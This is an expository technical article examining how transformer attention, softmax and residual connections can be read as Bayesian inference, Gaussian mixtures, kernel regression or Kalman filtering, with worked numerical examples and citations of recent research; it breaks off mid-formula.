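# Transformer attention and residual connections read as probabilistic inference

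## The transformer layer and Bayes' rule

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a probability for each token that might come next. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and most large language models now use a simplified version called the decoder-only transformer. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem of probability, determines how much a belief should change in response to new evidence.

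Several research groups have described parts of the transformer using Bayes' rule. In some readings, attention, the operation that carries information from one position in the text to another, is an inference about which earlier token is the relevant source, or a noisy measurement of a hidden quantity. In others, the residual connection, which carries a layer's input forward unchanged, is a prior belief, and the layer's output is the correction to it. A reading explains more if it predicts what happens when someone changes a number inside a trained network than if it only rewrites a formula.

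### One token through a decoder-only transformer

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) uses the example prompt "The Earth revolves around the". At the last token, "the", a good model should give a high probability to "sun" as the next word.

The network first looks up a vector for "the" in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the same wherever the word occurs. Some designs then add a second vector that encodes the word's position, while others introduce position later, inside attention. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the vector has 2,880 components, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later sublayer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based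 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole account of the architecture around this stream.

A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

h' = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h'' = h' + FFN(Norm(h'))

The bare h in the first line and the bare h' in the second are the residual connections, or skip connections. Norm stands for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each component. Many current models, including gpt-oss, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The normalised vector goes only into the sublayer, and the copy on the residual connection keeps its original size. The two equations describe modern practice; early transformers,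 including the 2017 original, normalised after each sublayer.

Attention begins with three learned matrices. Applied to the normalised vector at position i, they give a query qᵢ (what the position seeks), a key kᵢ (what it offers for matching) and a value vᵢ (what it passes on if matched). The score between the query at position i and the key at position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division keeps scores on a steady scale: if the components are independent with mean zero and variance one, the dot product has variance dₖ, and dividing by √dₖ brings this back to one. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

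αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

Position i can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the network sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The output is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. If "revolves" had a weight of 0.7, its value vector would make up 70 per cent of the average.

Each layer runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel with different learned matrices. A gpt-oss layer has 64 query heads of dimension 64 but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight query heads share each set. Together the heads produce 4,096 numbers, which another learned matrix maps back to the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions.

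The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately, so attention is the only place in the layer where "Earth" can affect what happens at "the". In its basic form, the feed-forward sublayer multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to every component and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token.

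After the last layer, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one logit, an unnormalised score, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. Because every sublayer has only added to the stream, the original embedding of "the" is still one term in the final sum. The direct path runs from that embedding through the residual connections to the unembedding. It bypasses every attention and feed-forward sublayer, so it carries no information about the Earth.

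In some newer designs, the residual connection does more than carry a copy forward. *mHC* (2025), a method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes the update, in which learned matrices mix the streams, select what the sublayer receives and distribute its output among them. The mixing matrix has non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one. This constraint keeps the signal from growing out of control, but the matrix no longer leaves each stream unchanged. Most existing interpretability methods and most Bayesian readings of the residual connection assume a single stream.

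### Bayes' rule as addition

For a hypothesis H and observed data D, Bayes' rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the belief before the evidence. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds, and P(H | D) is the posterior, the belief afterwards. The denominator P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. It drops out when one divides the rule for H by the rule for its negation:

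posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one page in five in a pile comes from a legal contract. The prior odds that a page picked at random is from a contract are 1:4. The page contains the word "hereinafter", and suppose that this is eight times as probable on a contract page as on any other. The posterior odds are 8 × 1/4, or 2:1, a probability of two thirds. In natural logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

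−1.386 + 2.079 = 0.693

The left side adds the prior log-odds to the log of the likelihood ratio, which gives the posterior log-odds. Each further piece of evidence adds another term. Chedid works through a case with two possible sources of a string of letters, equally likely at the start. The first emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the second has these probabilities reversed. Each A adds log 4, or 1.386, to the log-odds of the first source, and each B subtracts the same amount. After AAB the log-odds are 1.386, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the first source has probability 0.8. The order of the letters doesn't matter here, and only the running total needs to be stored.

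The forecast for the next letter is the average of the two sources' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The probability of A is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This average, called the posterior predictive, accounts for both the randomness of the letters and the uncertainty about which source produced them.

In log-odds form, Bayes' rule adds a term to a running total for each observation, much like each transformer sublayer adds a vector to the residual stream. Much of the interest in reading residual connections as priors starts from this similarity. The similarity isn't enough to support that reading, because a log-odds is a single number with a definition, while the components of a residual stream have no stated meaning until someone finds one.

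### Where softmax meets Bayes' rule

With more than two hypotheses, give hypothesis j the prior πⱼ and the likelihood ℓⱼ. Bayes' rule then reads

πⱼℓⱼ / Σᵣ πᵣℓᵣ = exp(log πⱼ + log ℓⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(log πᵣ + log ℓᵣ)

and the right-hand side is softmax applied to log prior plus log likelihood. In the contract example, let "hereinafter" turn up on 8 per cent of contract pages and 1 per cent of others. The two scores are log 0.2 + log 0.08 = −4.135 and log 0.8 + log 0.01 = −4.828, and their softmax is two thirds and one third, as before. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the scores need not be exact log-probabilities; only their differences count.

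For two hypotheses, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts log-odds to a probability. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses this form to merge two beliefs m₀ and m₁ about the same yes-or-no question by converting each to log-odds, adding them, and applying the sigmoid. Two beliefs of 0.8, or odds of 4:1 each, combine to odds of 16:1, or a probability of about 0.94, provided they rest on independent evidence and the prior was even. The paper locates the Bayesian step in the feed-forward sublayer and treats the attention softmax as a lookup, while other researchers locate the inference in the attention weights. The same identity fits both places because softmax-like functions appear in several parts of a transformer.

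Any softmax can be read as a posterior, even in a network with random weights. For any scores sⱼ and any positive prior πⱼ, defining the likelihood ℓⱼ as proportional to exp(sⱼ)/πⱼ makes the softmax of the scores the posterior. This reading is informative only when something independent of the softmax determines what the hypotheses are and why the scores should measure their prior and likelihood. Chedid, who derives the standard attention weights from a Gaussian model of how queries arise, acknowledges that a structural resemblance to Bayesian averaging does not by itself make attention weights posterior probabilities.

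### What cross-entropy training rewards

Softmax is not the only link. Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y | c), where c is the context, y the token that really follows, and q the model's forecast. Suppose that behind each text lies some hidden variable θ, such as its language, its topic or the rule that a list of examples follows. For a given context the true distribution of the next token is

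p(y | c) = Σ_θ p(θ | c) p(y | θ, c)

which is the posterior predictive. The expected loss of a forecast q in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ_y p log q = −Σ_y p log p + Σ_y p log(p/q)

The term −Σ_y p log p does not depend on the forecast q. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, we have Σ_y p log(q/p) ≤ Σ_y p(q/p − 1) ≤ 0, where the sums run over tokens with p > 0, and the divergence is the negative of the first sum. Equality in log x ≤ x − 1 holds only at x = 1, so the divergence is zero only when q equals p. This holds in every context that can occur, so the predictor with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the posterior predictive.

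In the two-source example, a predictor that picks the more likely source after AAB gives A a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.68. This overconfidence raises its average loss by about 0.04 nats (units of natural logarithm) per forecast, so training discourages it.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of this argument for networks with memory. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves it again and describes the result as "architecture-agnostic", which is its most important property here. The proof does not involve attention or residual connections, or even require a neural network.

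Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, point out that training by gradient steps on a finite sample does not guarantee how close a network gets to the exact Bayesian prediction. They studied prior-data fitted networks, which learn to predict entries in tables by training on synthetic tables drawn from a known prior. Where they could approximate the exact answer by long simulation, the trained networks came very close to it, with larger gaps at table sizes that were rare in training. The "prior" in such results is the mix of data the network trained on, so if the data at deployment have a different mix, the best predictor also differs.

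A network whose outputs match a Bayesian calculation has done what its training rewarded, and the match does not show which component was responsible. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention, on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal ones. Agarwal and colleagues tested a transformer and an LSTM on inferring a one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.007 bits on average, and the LSTM's by 0.009. Their LSTM failed on two other tasks, however, so architecture does affect which posteriors a network can learn to match.

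A network may not contain a recognisable posterior. *Position* (2025) describes prior-data fitted networks as approximating the posterior predictive without first building a distribution over the hidden variables.

### Three kinds of claim

A probabilistic reading of a transformer can therefore be one of three kinds of claim. The first is an algebraic identity: under stated assumptions, the formula for some component equals the formula for some Bayesian quantity. This can be checked mathematically, without a trained network. The second is that the network's forecasts match the exact Bayesian forecasts for the same inputs, which can be tested only on a task where the exact answer is computable. The third is about mechanism, that a particular internal quantity represents the belief and the network computes its forecasts from it.

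Matching outputs may provide no evidence that two systems share a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain that give identical outputs for identical inputs at a fixed delay, so no number of trials at that delay can tell them apart by their outputs. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20:1 in about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then copied the activity of chosen units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output followed the copied activity. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

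Examining a network's internal activity helps, but finding a posterior there does not show that the network uses it. Researchers often fit a small model, called a probe, to recover a variable from this activity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the network may not use the information a probe recovers. When Mikulik and colleagues mapped the internal states of the optimal predictors onto those of their LSTMs, the fit was often no worse for untrained networks than for trained ones. They suspected that even random recurrent connections retain enough of the input history for a flexible mapping to fit well.

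Changing the internal activity is a stronger test, but its results can be hard to interpret. If deleting an attention head makes the forecasts worse, the head mattered, but many accounts of what it was doing would fit that result. Later components can also partly compensate for the loss, which hides how much the head contributed. Hu and colleagues therefore ask for interventions whose effects can be predicted in advance from the proposed role.

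In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 very small transformers on sequences in which one two-valued cause influences two observable effects. They found a direction in the residual stream that tracked the evidence about the cause. Bayes' rule determines how a change in belief about the cause should change the forecast for an effect not yet seen. When they shifted the stream along that direction, the two forecasts moved together in close to the relation the rule prescribes. This is evidence that the networks use that direction to compute their forecasts, and not just that their outputs match Bayes' rule. However, the networks had only about 4,000 parameters, and the researchers say their results do not transfer directly to large models.

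### Beliefs about the text and uncertainty about the weights

"Bayesian" has another established use in machine learning, in which the uncertain quantity is the network's own weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over them. An ordinary transformer has a single setting, fixed once training ends. Its implicit belief about θ, for instance about whether the page is a contract, can change as it processes a prompt. The fixed weights encode the prior for that belief, which is learned in training.

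A network's probabilities can express uncertainty about θ without reflecting uncertainty about its weights. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in their random seed and training sample, and found that their forecasts still disagreed somewhat, even with more data and larger models. Each network gave graded probabilities for its predictions, but none of those probabilities reflected the disagreement. Averaging the networks' forecasts improved them. The Bayesian readings of attention and residual connections concern the belief about θ. Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that their own results don't show a posterior over weights, and they describe what they demonstrate as a property of the function from inputs to outputs.

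## Attention weights as probabilities over sources

The hidden variable behind a whole text can be its language or its topic. For a single attention head, researchers usually choose something smaller: the position that holds the information the current token needs. Chedid uses the sentence "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling." Suppose that at "cooling" some head puts a weight of 0.8 on "sample" and 0.2 on "refrigerator". Let Jᵢ be the source position for the token at position i, and let K and V stand for the keys and values that position i can reach. The direct reading sets

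P(Jᵢ = j | qᵢ, K) = αᵢⱼ

so "sample" is the source with probability 0.8. Now let Yᵢ be the information that the source supplies, its payload, and suppose that the payload averages vⱼ when the source is j. If the values give no further clue to which source is right, then

E[Yᵢ | qᵢ, K, V] = Σⱼ P(Jᵢ = j | qᵢ, K) vⱼ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

and the right-hand side is the head's output. Attention is then a soft retrieval, a lookup that returns the expected entry instead of a single one. The network never draws a source at random, because it computes the expectation directly.

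Any positive weights that sum to one can be read as probabilities over sources, so this reading assumes nothing about where queries come from, and no set of attention weights could contradict it. "Source" also has a loose meaning in later layers, where the value vector at "sample" already contains information that earlier layers brought there from other words.

*Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) models translation with a hidden variable, the alignment, which is the source word that the next word of the translation renders. In this model, the attention weights are a prior over the alignment, held before the next word is known. Once the word y is known, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to αᵢⱼ P(y | Jᵢ = j). If the word that follows "cooling" had probability 0.1 with "sample" as the source and 0.6 with "refrigerator", the weights of 0.8 and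 0.2 would become 0.4 and 0.6. The same weights can therefore be a prior with respect to the next word and a posterior with respect to the query, although calling them a posterior requires a model of how the query carries evidence.

### A Gaussian model of the query

Two Apple researchers supplied such a model. Movellan and Gabbur (2020), in *Probabilistic Transformers*, treated the keys as the centres of a mixture of Gaussians, and Chedid's derivation follows theirs. Nature first picks a source j with prior probability πᵢⱼ. The query is then the key kⱼ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every component. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of source j is

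−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / 2σ² = −‖qᵢ‖² / 2σ² + qᵢ · kⱼ / σ² − ‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ²

The term in ‖qᵢ‖² is the same for every source, so it cancels when the posterior probabilities are made to sum to one. Adding the log prior to what remains gives the score

bᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / σ² − ‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ² + log πᵢⱼ

and the posterior is the softmax of these scores. With σ² = √dₖ, the dot-product term is exactly the standard attention score. The other two terms have no counterpart in standard attention, so they must add up to the same number for every source. That happens if all keys have the same norm and the prior is uniform. For keys of unequal norm it happens only if

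πᵢⱼ ∝ exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2√dₖ)

which makes long keys more probable sources before any query arrives. The variance √dₖ is also a choice made to match the formula, since nothing in the Gaussian story requires the noise to have that size. (If the variance differed from key to key, its inverse, the precision, would add a further bias to the scores.)

The conflict appears in a small example with dₖ = 4, so that σ² = 2. The query has length 1, and two keys point in the same direction with lengths 1 and 3. The short key equals the query. The long key is at distance 2 from the query, so its log-likelihood is lower by 2²/(2σ²) = 4/4 = 1.

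| | Short key (length 1) | Long key (length 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian posterior, uniform prior | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Standard attention | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Prior that reconciles them | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The attention scores are 1/2 and 3/2, so standard attention puts most of its weight on the long key, although the query matches the short one perfectly. The Gaussian model gives the same answer only if the prior odds are e², about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the long key. The likelihood then reduces these odds to e, about 2.7 to 1.

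Movellan and Gabbur's own version also gives each source a Gaussian distribution over values, so their prior grows with the norm of the value vector as well. It looks for the most probable value by expectation maximisation, which alternates between weighting the sources and re-estimating the value. In general the weights depend on the current estimate, so the algorithm has to iterate. The method reduces to standard attention as the precision of the values goes to zero, because the weights then depend only on the query and one pass is enough. Chedid uses the mean of the payload instead of its most probable value, and does not need this limit.

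The Gaussian model has led to at least one useful change to attention. *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan, 2021) uses the model in a network that separates an object from its background while a person corrects it with clicks. Before computing the output, the network moves each key towards the queries that give it weight, which is the mixture model's update when queries are treated as data about where the keys should be. Without any corrective clicks, this step raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 10 percentage points. Ordinary transformers don't have this step, so the gain is little evidence of what they compute.

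### Whether the norm-dependent prior describes anything

The norm-dependent prior is chosen to make the posterior match the attention weights, so the match is not evidence that a network uses that prior. The special case of equal norms, however, can be tested by measuring the norms.

*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) reports key norms for one open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with every key recorded as the model processed a short technical prompt and generated 128 tokens. The norms varied widely within each layer, and their median grew substantially with depth. Even modest differences matter because the prior depends on the squared norm. With dₖ = 64, a key of length 12 would need a prior about 16 times that of a key of length 10. Some models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product, which makes the key norms equal unless a learned scaling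 of the components follows.

If queries really came from the mixture, a key's posterior probability, averaged over many queries, would equal its norm-dependent prior. In the small example, about 88 per cent of queries would originate at the long key. Longer keys should therefore receive more attention on average. But *A Simple and Effective L₂ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) found that keys with a low norm often had higher attention scores in trained language models. A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of all past tokens, and the paper's method uses the correlation to save memory by deleting the pairs whose keys have the largest norms. According to *Q-Filters* (2025), this could halve the memory needed for the pairs without changing those models' performance.

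*Q-Filters* attributes the pattern to the uneven spread of query and key directions. Lengthening a key raises its score if it points the same way as the query and lowers it if it points away, so longer keys get less attention where most queries point away from most keys. In the Gaussian model, a query should lie near the key that produced it, so queries that cluster on the far side of the keys fit the model poorly. This is evidence against the model as a description of how queries arise in many heads. It doesn't refute the model for every head, because the correlation was weak in some layers and neither paper set out to test the mixture model. The algebraic identity is unaffected because it holds for any keys.

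### Graphs, kernels and Hopfield memories

Other derivations reach the same weights without a penalty on key norms. *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (Singh and Buckley, 2023) treats tokens as nodes of a graph with unknown edges. Each query node connects to exactly one key node, and all connections are equally likely a priori. Leaving aside the scaling by √dₖ, an edge between two nodes contributes a factor exp(q · k) to the joint probability. Every key is in the graph whichever edge exists, so any term that depends only on a key appears in every alternative and cancels. In the Gaussian mixture, only the chosen key enters the likelihood of the query, so its norm remains in the score.

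Singh and Buckley's posterior over edges is therefore standard attention with a uniform prior. For the two keys above, the prior is 0.5 for each, and the evidence favours the long key by a factor of e. In the Gaussian account, the prior is 0.119 for the short key and 0.881 for the long key, and the evidence favours the short key by a factor of e. Both accounts give weights of 0.269 for the short key and 0.731 for the long key, so the weights alone can't establish which account is right, or whether either is.

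The graph account suggests designs that the lookup analogy would not. If the edges are uncertain, the output can average over two-step paths as well as single edges. On a toy task where the target depended on two related earlier items, one layer of this "multihop" attention approached the performance of two ordinary layers, while one ordinary layer could not solve the task. Singh and Buckley restrict their claim to the attention computation of a single head and leave open whether the same account applies to several heads and layers.

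Statisticians have a still plainer reading, with no hidden source at all. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown function at a point q as a weighted average of observed values vⱼ, where the weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar q is to each observed input kⱼ:

f(q) = Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ)

The output of one attention head is a Nadaraya-Watson estimate with the kernel κ(q, k) = exp(q · k / √dₖ), as *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) sets out. This kernel is unusual because it keeps growing as a key gets longer. The more familiar Gaussian kernel depends only on distance, and *Local Linear Attention* (2025) recovers softmax attention from it exactly when queries and keys are normalised. The same condition applies to the Gaussian mixture because its likelihood is the Gaussian kernel.

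*Test-time regression* (2025) calls attention of this kind a locally constant regressor. Near the query, it fits a constant vector c to the values by minimising Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ)‖vⱼ − c‖², and the solution is the weighted average of the values. The weights then measure closeness and need not represent beliefs. Changing the kernel also changes the kind of attention. The Gaussian kernel is never zero, so every position gets some weight, but *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses other classical kernels to obtain attention with many weights of exactly zero. If these weights were posterior probabilities, a single query would be enough to rule out those sources entirely.

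A Hopfield network is a memory that stores patterns and recovers one of them from a noisy or partial cue. In the modern version, which Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues linked to attention in 2020, the stored patterns are vectors x₁, …, xₙ and the cue is a vector ξ. Each state of ξ has an energy,

E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · ξ)

whose gradient is ξ minus the softmax-weighted average of the patterns. One gradient step of size one therefore replaces ξ with

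Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(xⱼ · ξ) xⱼ

Hopfield retrieval is attention with the stored patterns as both keys and values. If the patterns are well separated, the result is close to the stored pattern nearest the cue. A transformer head has a separate value matrix, so its output need not resemble the keys it matched. Singh and Buckley use this difference to distinguish the two, describing Hopfield retrieval as inferring the hidden state of a node and a transformer head as averaging an arbitrary learned function over the possible edges.

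In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, Shim (2022) derives a similar step from the log-sum term alone and acknowledges the problems. Shim's account and the Hopfield one both initially ignore the query, key and value matrices, which are the only things an attention sublayer learns. If each head's matrices distort space differently, adding the heads' outputs combines gradient steps taken in different spaces, which Shim calls incoherent. The feed-forward sublayer also doesn't fit either account.

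Exact retrieval is not always the best use of such a memory either. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, gave a network a set of example vectors and one noisy vector to clean up. For certain restricted versions of this task, a single attention layer can reach the Bayes-optimal solution, and their trained layer did so by taking one gradient step on a Hopfield energy. The result was better than returning any one of the examples, because an average of the examples weighted by plausibility has a lower expected squared error than the single most plausible one. The trained attention layer does compute a posterior mean here, but on a problem chosen so that a posterior mean is the right answer.

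### Masks and position biases as priors

Many transformers add to each attention score a number bᵢⱼ that depends on position. Inside the softmax, bᵢⱼ acts as a log prior over sources. The causal mask is then a prior that excludes later positions and is uniform over the rest. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a fixed slope m times the distance between the two positions. With m = 0.5, each step back multiplies the prior by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. A token ten positions further back then needs a score 5 higher to get the same weight.

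ALiBi's bias is −m(i − j) = −mi + mj. The term −mi is the same for every key, so it cancels, leaving a bonus that grows with the key's position. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves this for a wider family of biases, including the one the Forgetting Transformer adds to its scores. In all of them, a preference for nearby tokens amounts to a fixed ranking of the keys that depends on the query's position only through the mask.

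Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, derives the prior without any story about how queries arise. Suppose one wants weights p that put as much as possible on high scores while staying close to a reference distribution π, and so maximises

Σⱼ pⱼ sⱼ − KL(p ‖ π)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is pⱼ ∝ πⱼ exp(sⱼ), and a uniform π gives standard attention. Bayes' rule solves the same problem when the scores are log-likelihoods. Here they are only scores, so π is a prior in the sense of a default, the distribution that the weights return to when the scores are uninformative.

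That return has a precise form. Let ω be the difference between the highest and lowest content score for a query. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, show that

πⱼ exp(−ω) ≤ pⱼ ≤ πⱼ exp(ω)

because the normaliser Σᵣ πᵣ exp(sᵣ) must lie between the exponentials of the lowest and the highest score. If no two scores differ by more than 0.1, every weight is within about 10 per cent of its prior.

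Litman and Guo then made the prior a separate trainable part of the network. They trained a small model on artificial sequences in which each token copied the first token, copied the previous one or was noise. The learned prior had peaks at the first and the previous position, as it should. They also trained two language models with 1.23 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, one with the trainable prior and one with RoPE, the common method of encoding position by rotating queries and keys. At the training length, perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) was almost the same, 20.75 with the trainable prior and 20.82 with RoPE. On texts eight times as long, it was 24.77 with the trainable prior and 417.43 with RoPE.

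The prior in these networks is a set of parameters that researchers can inspect and change, so it is more definite than the norm-dependent prior of the Gaussian model. The perplexities show that it represents position well, but they would be the same even if the scores it modifies had nothing to do with likelihoods.

RoPE doesn't divide neatly into prior and likelihood because it rotates the query and key vectors before the dot product. Position therefore affects how well a query and a key match, and the size of the effect depends on their norms. Researchers divide even additive schemes differently. Singh and Buckley assign relative position encodings to the prior and absolute ones to the evidence, while Gabbur and colleagues let relative position enter both.

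### What a posterior mean can lose

Suppose that the assumptions hold and a head's output zᵢ really is the posterior mean of the payload. For any other estimate a, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖Yᵢ − a‖² = E‖Yᵢ − zᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ − a‖²

where the expectations are conditional on the query, keys and values. No estimate beats zᵢ on this measure. But language models train on next-token prediction, and a vector can be the best estimate of the payload without being enough for the best forecast.

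Later layers apply a non-linear function G to the average value, whereas the posterior predictive averages the forecasts that each source would give, so the results can differ. Chedid's example has two equally probable sources with values −1 and 1, and G(v) = v². Averaging first gives G(0) = 0, while applying G first gives an average of 1. The two orders agree when one source has all the weight, or when the values are next-token distributions and nothing non-linear follows. For example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) average to (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), which is the correct forecast.

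Deng and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a model averages before or after predicting. They trained LSTM translation systems with the same architecture and number of parameters on a German–English dataset. Ordinary attention, which averages the word vectors and then predicts, reached a perplexity of 7.17. A system that made a separate prediction from each source word and then averaged the predictions reached 6.34, which is about 0.12 nats per token lower. Its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 33.29 rather than 32.77, and its attention was more concentrated. Each of these systems had a single attention step. A transformer would have to average over every combination of sources across its heads and layers. Two heads with 100 positions each already give 10,000 combinations, and Deng and colleagues estimated that the best translation models of 2018 used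 the equivalent of 150 attention queries per word.

One result suggests that ordinary training brings the two computations closer together. Systems trained with ordinary attention performed only slightly worse when Deng and colleagues tested them by averaging separate predictions from the five most heavily weighted source words, whereas systems trained on averaged predictions performed badly when tested with ordinary attention. Deng and colleagues took this as a possible sign that ordinary attention approximates the alignment model.

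A forecast can fall short for two separate reasons, and Chedid uses a decomposition from Jorge Silva and colleagues (2024) to tell them apart. Let S be the representation that reaches the final prediction step, which Chedid calls the prediction head (it has nothing to do with attention heads). Let p* be the true next-token distribution given the full context, pˢ the best possible forecast from S alone, and p̂ the forecast that the network makes. Averaged over contexts,

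E[KL(p* ‖ p̂)] = E[KL(p* ‖ pˢ)] + E[KL(pˢ ‖ p̂)]

The term with p* and pˢ is the representation loss, which comes from information that S no longer contains. The term with pˢ and p̂ is the prediction-head error, which comes from using S badly.

Suppose two contexts are equally common. In the first, an attention head gives equal weight to values of −1 and 1, and in the second, both values are 0. The average is 0 in both cases. If nothing else in the representation separates the contexts, every later computation gives the same result for both. Suppose also that the true probabilities of two possible next tokens are (0.9, 0.1) after the first context and (0.1, 0.9) after the second. The best forecast from S is then (0.5, 0.5), and the representation loss is 0.368 nats. A prediction head that outputs (0.6, 0.4) adds 0.020 nats. Further training of the prediction head could remove the 0.020 nats,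 but the 0.368 would remain as long as the network maps both contexts to the same representation.

A real transformer can also distinguish the contexts in other ways. Another head may weight the same positions differently, and the residual connection carries the token's own vector forward without averaging it. The representation loss therefore depends on everything that reaches the prediction head, and one attention head's posterior mean does not determine it, whether or not that mean is correct.

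## The residual connection as a prior and attention as a measurement

Even if a head's output is the posterior mean of some payload, the layer still has to combine it with the vector already at that position, which a transformer does by adding the two. The Kalman filter (Kalman, 1960) combines an existing estimate with a new measurement, weighting each by its reliability. If a transformer layer works like one step of this filter, the residual connection carries the prior and attention supplies the measurement. Reliability would then determine how much the context changes the existing vector, which might also matter when a prompt conflicts with learned facts.

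### The filter in one dimension

The filter measures reliability by precision, the inverse of a variance. Suppose the current estimate of a hidden number x is 2, with precision 3, and an instrument with precision 1 gives a reading of 6. If both errors are Gaussian, the posterior mean is the x that minimises

3(x − 2)² + 1(x − 6)²

which is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3. The filter gets the same answer by correcting the old estimate. It takes the gap between measurement and estimate, known as the innovation, and adds a fraction of it:

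2 + ¼ × (6 − 2) = 3

The fraction is the gain, K = 1/(3 + 1), which is the measurement's precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. The precisions add, so the new estimate has precision 4. A reading of 60 would have given the same gain and precision, because the filter doesn't lower the instrument's assumed reliability after a surprising reading.

The hidden number may also drift randomly before the next reading. If the drift has variance 1/4, the variance of the estimate rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the estimate's precision falls from 4 to 2. Another reading with precision 1 then has a gain of 1/3. Without this added variance, called process noise, the gain would be 1/5 and would keep shrinking towards zero with more readings.

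### A transformer layer as one step of the filter

*Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2026) assigns each part of a layer to a stage of a Kalman filter. Attention makes the observation, the residual addition performs the update, and the feed-forward sublayer predicts the state that the next layer receives. In this scheme, an ordinary transformer computes the estimates but not their precisions. The group therefore built the Bayesian Filtering Transformer, which keeps a precision for every component of the residual stream at every position.

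Its attention weights depend on reliability as well as relevance. If αᵢⱼ is the ordinary attention weight and λ̄ⱼ the precision of position j, averaged over its components, then

wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼλ̄ⱼ / Σᵣ αᵢᵣλ̄ᵣ

eᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

If one position has attention weight 0.6 and precision 1, and another has attention weight 0.4 and precision 3, multiplying each weight by its precision and renormalizing gives new weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the log of each position's precision, log λ̄ⱼ, to its attention score before the softmax has the same effect, so log precision enters the formula in the same place as a log prior over sources.

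The precision ρᵢ of the output eᵢ depends on how well the values agree. For each component,

1/ρᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(vⱼ − eᵢ)² + 1/dₖ] / (nᵢ + 1), with nᵢ = 1/Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²

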